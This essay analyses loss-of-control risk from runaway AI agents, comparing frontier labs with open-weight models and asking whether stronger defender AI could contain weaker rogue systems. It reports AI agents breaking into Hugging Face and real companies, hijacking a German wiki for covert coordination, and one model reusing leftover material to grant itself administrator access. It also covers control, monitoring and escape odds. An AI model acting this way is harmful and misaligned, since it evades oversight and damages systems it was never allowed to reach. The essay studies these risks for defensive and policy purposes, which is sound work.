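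Incident databases also introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and at least three of its entries cover the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the incident with the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone counting entries by year would count one incident three times, twice in the wrong year. Incidents at famous companies attract the most coverage, so they are probably the most likely to appear more than once.

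Rates are no easier to interpret, because nobody knows how many agents are running. Even within one company, the rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic's July search covered hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The later search covered far more material and found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. Neither rate is much of a guide to the behavior of a coding agent at a small firm.

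### Who would have noticed?

The shortage of reported cases from outside the labs is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. Many small firms and hobbyists keep no such records, and those who do rarely have a reason to publish what they find.

The distortion could be large. As an invented example, suppose the public record contains ten incidents from frontier labs and two from everyone else. If half of the labs' incidents become public but only one in 1,000 of the others' do, the true totals are 20 and 2,000. Everyone else would then have had 100 times as many incidents as the labs, despite having a fifth as many in the public record.

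The distortion should be smaller for serious incidents, because their victims can report them. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before it could name the operator, and would presumably have done the same if the agents had belonged to a start-up. The lack of a comparable break-in traced to an outsider's runaway agent is therefore some evidence that weaker agents had not yet caused one by accident.

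This evidence is limited, though, because victims may not notice a runaway agent or may mistake it for a human hacker. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, and the ROME team at first suspected a human hacker. Such cases would probably have stayed unexplained without a lab to search its records and come forward.

The labs' reporting is also uneven. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face break-in but did not mention the wiki until journalists did. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. A lab that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of a lab's safety.

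### None of the incidents was unrecoverable

In each of these cases, people regained control or the agents stopped. But such a short list of incidents cannot rule out a high value of k, the chance that an unstopped run becomes unrecoverable. If there had been ten independent incidents, each with a 26% chance of becoming unrecoverable, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the ROME team controlled the machines their models were running on, so they could stop the agents by ending the runs. Anthropic found no case among its three break-ins in which Claude had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about an agent that has copied its own weights to computers its owner cannot reach, which is the situation where open weights matter most.

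Even on OpenAI's own machines, ending a run did not undo everything the agents had done. On 19 July, during a separate test, another OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind for creating login credentials. It used this material to give itself new administrator access without having to repeat the break-in. Leftovers like these lower the capability that later agents need, so even an agent that could not have broken in by itself could gain access.

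## Whether stronger AI in other hands would contain a weaker rogue system

What happens to a runaway agent depends partly on who is trying to stop it and what tools they have. If a hobbyist loses control of a model several months behind the frontier, the people hunting for it could in principle use a much stronger one. In the formula, that would lower k for outsiders' agents by more than their own lack of skill does. Many AI safety researchers rely on some version of this argument when they treat loss of control as mainly a problem for the frontier labs.

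### The case for worrying mainly about the labs

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson spent a week at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and asked researchers there why nearly all work on control concerns models running inside frontier labs. Dickson recounts in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) that they were generally much less worried about open models. They usually reasoned that any dangerous ability would appear first in the labs' own models, and that the world could use the time before open models caught up to deal with them, for instance by stopping their release.

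Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for leaving out open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments. He guessed that in 2028 a minor lab might release an open-weight equivalent of the best model of February 2027. He doesn't think anybody has to stop the release, because by then, in his scenario, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. They would probably discover any terrorist group using the open model to build a bioweapon, and if the group succeeded anyway, they would know how to limit the damage.

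Dickson asked how a runaway AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone could run one. Kokotajlo answered that during an explosion in AI capabilities, an AI a year behind the leaders would be irrelevant. He added that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI would probably strike first at any rival that posed a real threat, though most rivals wouldn't pose one. He said more than once that he wasn't confident in any of this.

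Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a more modest claim, that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even if others lose control of theirs. The controlled models can defend against attacks from the rogue ones and compete with them for resources and in research. His argument does not depend on superintelligence. But he claims only that the world is better off with such defenders than without them, which leaves open whether they would win.

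### Would a lab warn anyone in time?

Dickson doubts that a lab would report a serious problem. He thinks Anthropic's safety policy probably made the strongest disclosure promises in 2025, but these covered only summaries of tests on deployed models, not models in development. Labs have a mixed record since then. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026 and restricted the model, much as the researchers at Constellation would have hoped. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it, but did not mention the German wiki until journalists did.

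A lab also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a January 2026 case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached real systems. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. By the time it could warn anyone, GLM-5.2, which performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, had been free to download since June.

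Even a timely warning may not lead to action, because there is no agreement on what evidence would justify stopping. On this point Dickson cites Shlegeris himself, who wrote in 2024 that he was not sure catching AI models trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw the models.

The clearest response from an open-weight developer so far came in August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks so that vetted partners could check it. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay is a real change in practice, but it added only two weeks to a lag of several months.

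### Is one open release enough?

Dickson argues that if even one developer keeps releasing powerful models, restraint by the others makes little difference, because careless people will use that developer's models. Some developers are committed to openness on principle. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that open models should be safer against unintentional harm, since more people can scrutinise them.

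Some users will also do reckless things with whatever AI is available. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

Dickson expects that rules against open models would have to apply worldwide, because companies would otherwise move the work abroad. Enforcement would be difficult too, since decades of laws against piracy have not kept pirated films off the internet. (He opposes such rules today, and raises the problem so that people can look for alternatives.)

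This argument is strongest for models that are already out. The most capable future releases will come from a handful of companies, mostly in China and the United States, so those two governments could greatly affect them. Policy analysts think tighter Chinese rules may be imminent, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). The Trump administration also appears to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one, so a halt to Chinese releases alone would give defenders roughly 12 more weeks, judging by the lags in early December.

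### Scenarios in which no stronger defender exists

The containment argument depends on the strongest AI being in responsible hands. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) described how that could fail if a very large number of people become able to build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, progress depends more on software than on computing power, individuals' computing power grows quickly, and organisations are bad at keeping secrets.

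Leading models still cost far too much for an individual to train, so the scenario has not happened in that form. But a person who can download a model does not need to train one. Bergal also mentions a variant in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but its defensive advantage is too small to protect against the unsafe systems that soon follow. This variant is the more serious challenge to Kokotajlo and Shlegeris, because the defence fails even if they are right about the lead.

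Some people on AI safety forums worry less for a different reason. They think agents built on language models will level off at about the ability of a smart human and could improve only through new training runs that take weeks or months, probably with people's consent. They also hope that an AI capable of taking over would have to be trained from scratch for that purpose, which few groups could afford.

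A ceiling like that would lower k for everyone, but once open models reached it, nobody would have a stronger system to use against them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by coming to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources.

The ceiling already looks doubtful, at least for hacking. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the break-in took the agents hours, while a skilled human would have needed weeks. The hope about training also looks doubtful. Nobody trained OpenAI's agents to seize servers, but they learned to look for shortcuts while training on ordinary tasks.

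### Are the stronger systems under control?

The most serious incidents of 2026 came from some of the most capable models. If the defenders' AI might act against its operators, giving it more power to hunt for rogue systems could create a worse problem than the one it solves.

How much a defending model's alignment matters depends on how much freedom its job requires. A security team can have a model read through logs and suggest what happened, while people check its conclusions and revoke passwords themselves. A model that tends to cut corners could still be useful for that. Kokotajlo's superintelligences would need much more freedom, including access to the intelligence agencies' data and the authority to act quickly. Those permissions would make a misaligned model at a frontier lab most dangerous. A plan that relies on powerful autonomous defenders therefore lowers the risk from AI outside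 the labs partly by raising the risk from AI inside them.

Dickson has a political objection as well. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he argues that finding every dangerous user of open models would require near-worldwide surveillance, backed by military force, by about 2028. Few AI leaders will publicly support that, and Amodei has warned that some uses of powerful AI for mass surveillance might deserve to count as crimes against humanity. Dickson also doubts that any one country could impose such surveillance on the rest, however capable its AI.

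Guarding against loss of control might not require such extensive surveillance. Authorities could monitor the data centres that very large models need without monitoring everybody's laptop, though that would do little about a small model spreading through cheap devices.

Dickson points out that if the labs pause while open models keep improving, they will delay the strong defensive AI that Kokotajlo is counting on.

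### A weaker model helped to catch a stronger one

In the best-documented case of AI defending against runaway AI, the defenders used the weaker model, the reverse of the scenario these researchers imagine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hugging Face investigated them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model months behind the frontier.

Hugging Face first detected the intrusion through an automatic system that used language models to sort security alerts. To learn what the attackers had done, the company ran analysis agents on a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

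The team tried frontier models before using GLM-5.2. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that this part of the company's disclosure drew even more attention than the break-in.

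Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on rented models.

Some of a defender's advantages don't depend on having a better model. Hugging Face owned the machines, had the logs, and could rebuild its servers and cancel passwords whenever it wanted. Its job was also easier because the agents were not trying to stay permanently and their test runs were ending anyway. If an agent had copied itself to computers owned by a hundred different people, no single defender would have had the same access and control over all of them.

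### Who gets the stronger model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in early April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had a model that could attack it. On 2 June, it announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it put a model of the same class on general sale with safeguards, according to Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

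Joshua Saxe objected to this order of events in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argued that most defenders could not use the best model, while attackers could download one nearly as good and run it where nobody would see. He also predicted a black market in access to open models.

Mythos protects many people who never use it, because a flaw that Mozilla fixes in Firefox disappears for everyone who installs the update. But this protection requires that an update exists and reaches the machine. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects the worst damage in old network cameras, door-entry panels and building heating systems, whose owners rarely patch them and often don't know they have them. A modestly capable agent could keep running on devices like these for a long time.

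Selective access can be a reasonable compromise, since the same answers that help a defender can also help a rival train a copy of the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is right, wider access to frontier models may reduce how far rivals lag behind, and defenders depend on that lag. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use its models with some safeguards removed, but a small firm is unlikely to have applied before it needs help.

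### Did the head start last long enough?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with the best systems can act before others have the same abilities without the safeguards. Mythos Preview is a good test of whether this lag is long enough.

Mythos clearly helped with finding flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence for Shlegeris's view. If a defender has already used Mythos to find and fix a program's flaws, an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 will probably find much less to exploit there.

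Fixing the flaws went far more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without a check first) | About 530 |
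| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic expects about 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious, so maintainers had patched roughly 2% of the likely total. That figure makes progress look worse than it was, because maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw and most still had weeks left. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the number of flaws waiting to be fixed was a bigger problem than the difficulty of fixing each one. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

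Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could rent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic does not say how serious those flaws were. Still, having staff who could change the code seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

Open models were catching up. In July, UK AISI and the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it access to the network.

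Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen report that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that, by the end of September, Anthropic was describing the model's hacking ability as Mythos-class and its safeguards as weak.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restrictions on powerful models, so it has some reason to emphasise the danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the danger may be overstated. It reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit, running code of its choice, on any of 41 test tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. By contrast, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes rapid progress on its own set of long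 hacking scenarios. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

So defenders had less than five months between the first restricted use of Mythos Preview and the release of an open model that was close to it at finding flaws. That was probably enough for a company with its own engineers, but it was tight for volunteer maintainers. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 22 May and the maintainer used the full 90 days, the patch came out on 20 August, and users had about a week to install it before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

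Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. A machine whose owner installs updates once a month would be exposed to any agent with comparable skill for most of that month.

Forecasts of a much longer head start have not held up so far. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall further behind as the labs stopped publishing their methods. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* concludes that capable AI spread instead. Kokotajlo's argument could still hold, because it relies on progress becoming so fast that even a short lag means an enormous difference in ability. But if open models are three months behind, the labs would need to gain in three months the lead he expected them to gain in a year.

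### Ordinary security and resilience

Defenders may not need stronger AI if ordinary precautions are enough. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, which is close to what Saxe predicted. But the agency thought the attacks were only faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw.

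That finding is about misuse, where a person directs the attack, and it only partly applies to runaway agents. Claude broke into real companies through weak passwords and similar mistakes, so the same precautions would probably have kept it out. They help less when the agent starts inside its operator's network with valid passwords. The agency could also judge only attacks that somebody had noticed, and its finding does not mean that most organisations follow the advice.

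Anthropic's update recommends much the same measures, such as safer default settings, a second login check and thorough logs, because they work even before a particular patch arrives. Several modest protections can have a large combined effect. If an escape needs ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one, defences that halve its chance at every step make escape about 1,000 times less likely. If the agent gets three tries at each step, they make escape only about 60 times less likely, so it helps a great deal to notice a failed attempt and shut the agent out.

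Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a general case for this kind of preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and call for institutions to reform. An older essay, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, similarly argues for building a world that could contain hostile AI, and suggests that this may be easier than making every AI safe.

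Resilience is useful against careless deployers because it works without their cooperation and without anyone knowing who they are. It also protects against a frontier lab's runaway agents. However, the open-source backlog suggests that organisations change slowly, and if so, they will adopt defences slowly too. A new model can spread across the world in a day, while a hospital might take years to replace an old computer system.

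Better security would also increase the labs' share of the risk, because basic precautions stop weak agents more often than strong ones. Suppose new defences cut a weak agent's chance of success at each of ten steps from 50% to 25%, but a strong agent's only from 90% to 80%. If neither can retry a failed step, the strong agent's chance of completing the whole escape rises from about 350 times the weak agent's to more than 100,000 times. That is far above the worked example's break-even ratio of 3,000, so most of the remaining risk would come from the labs. The weak agent would keep its old odds on any machine whose owner had not installed the defences.
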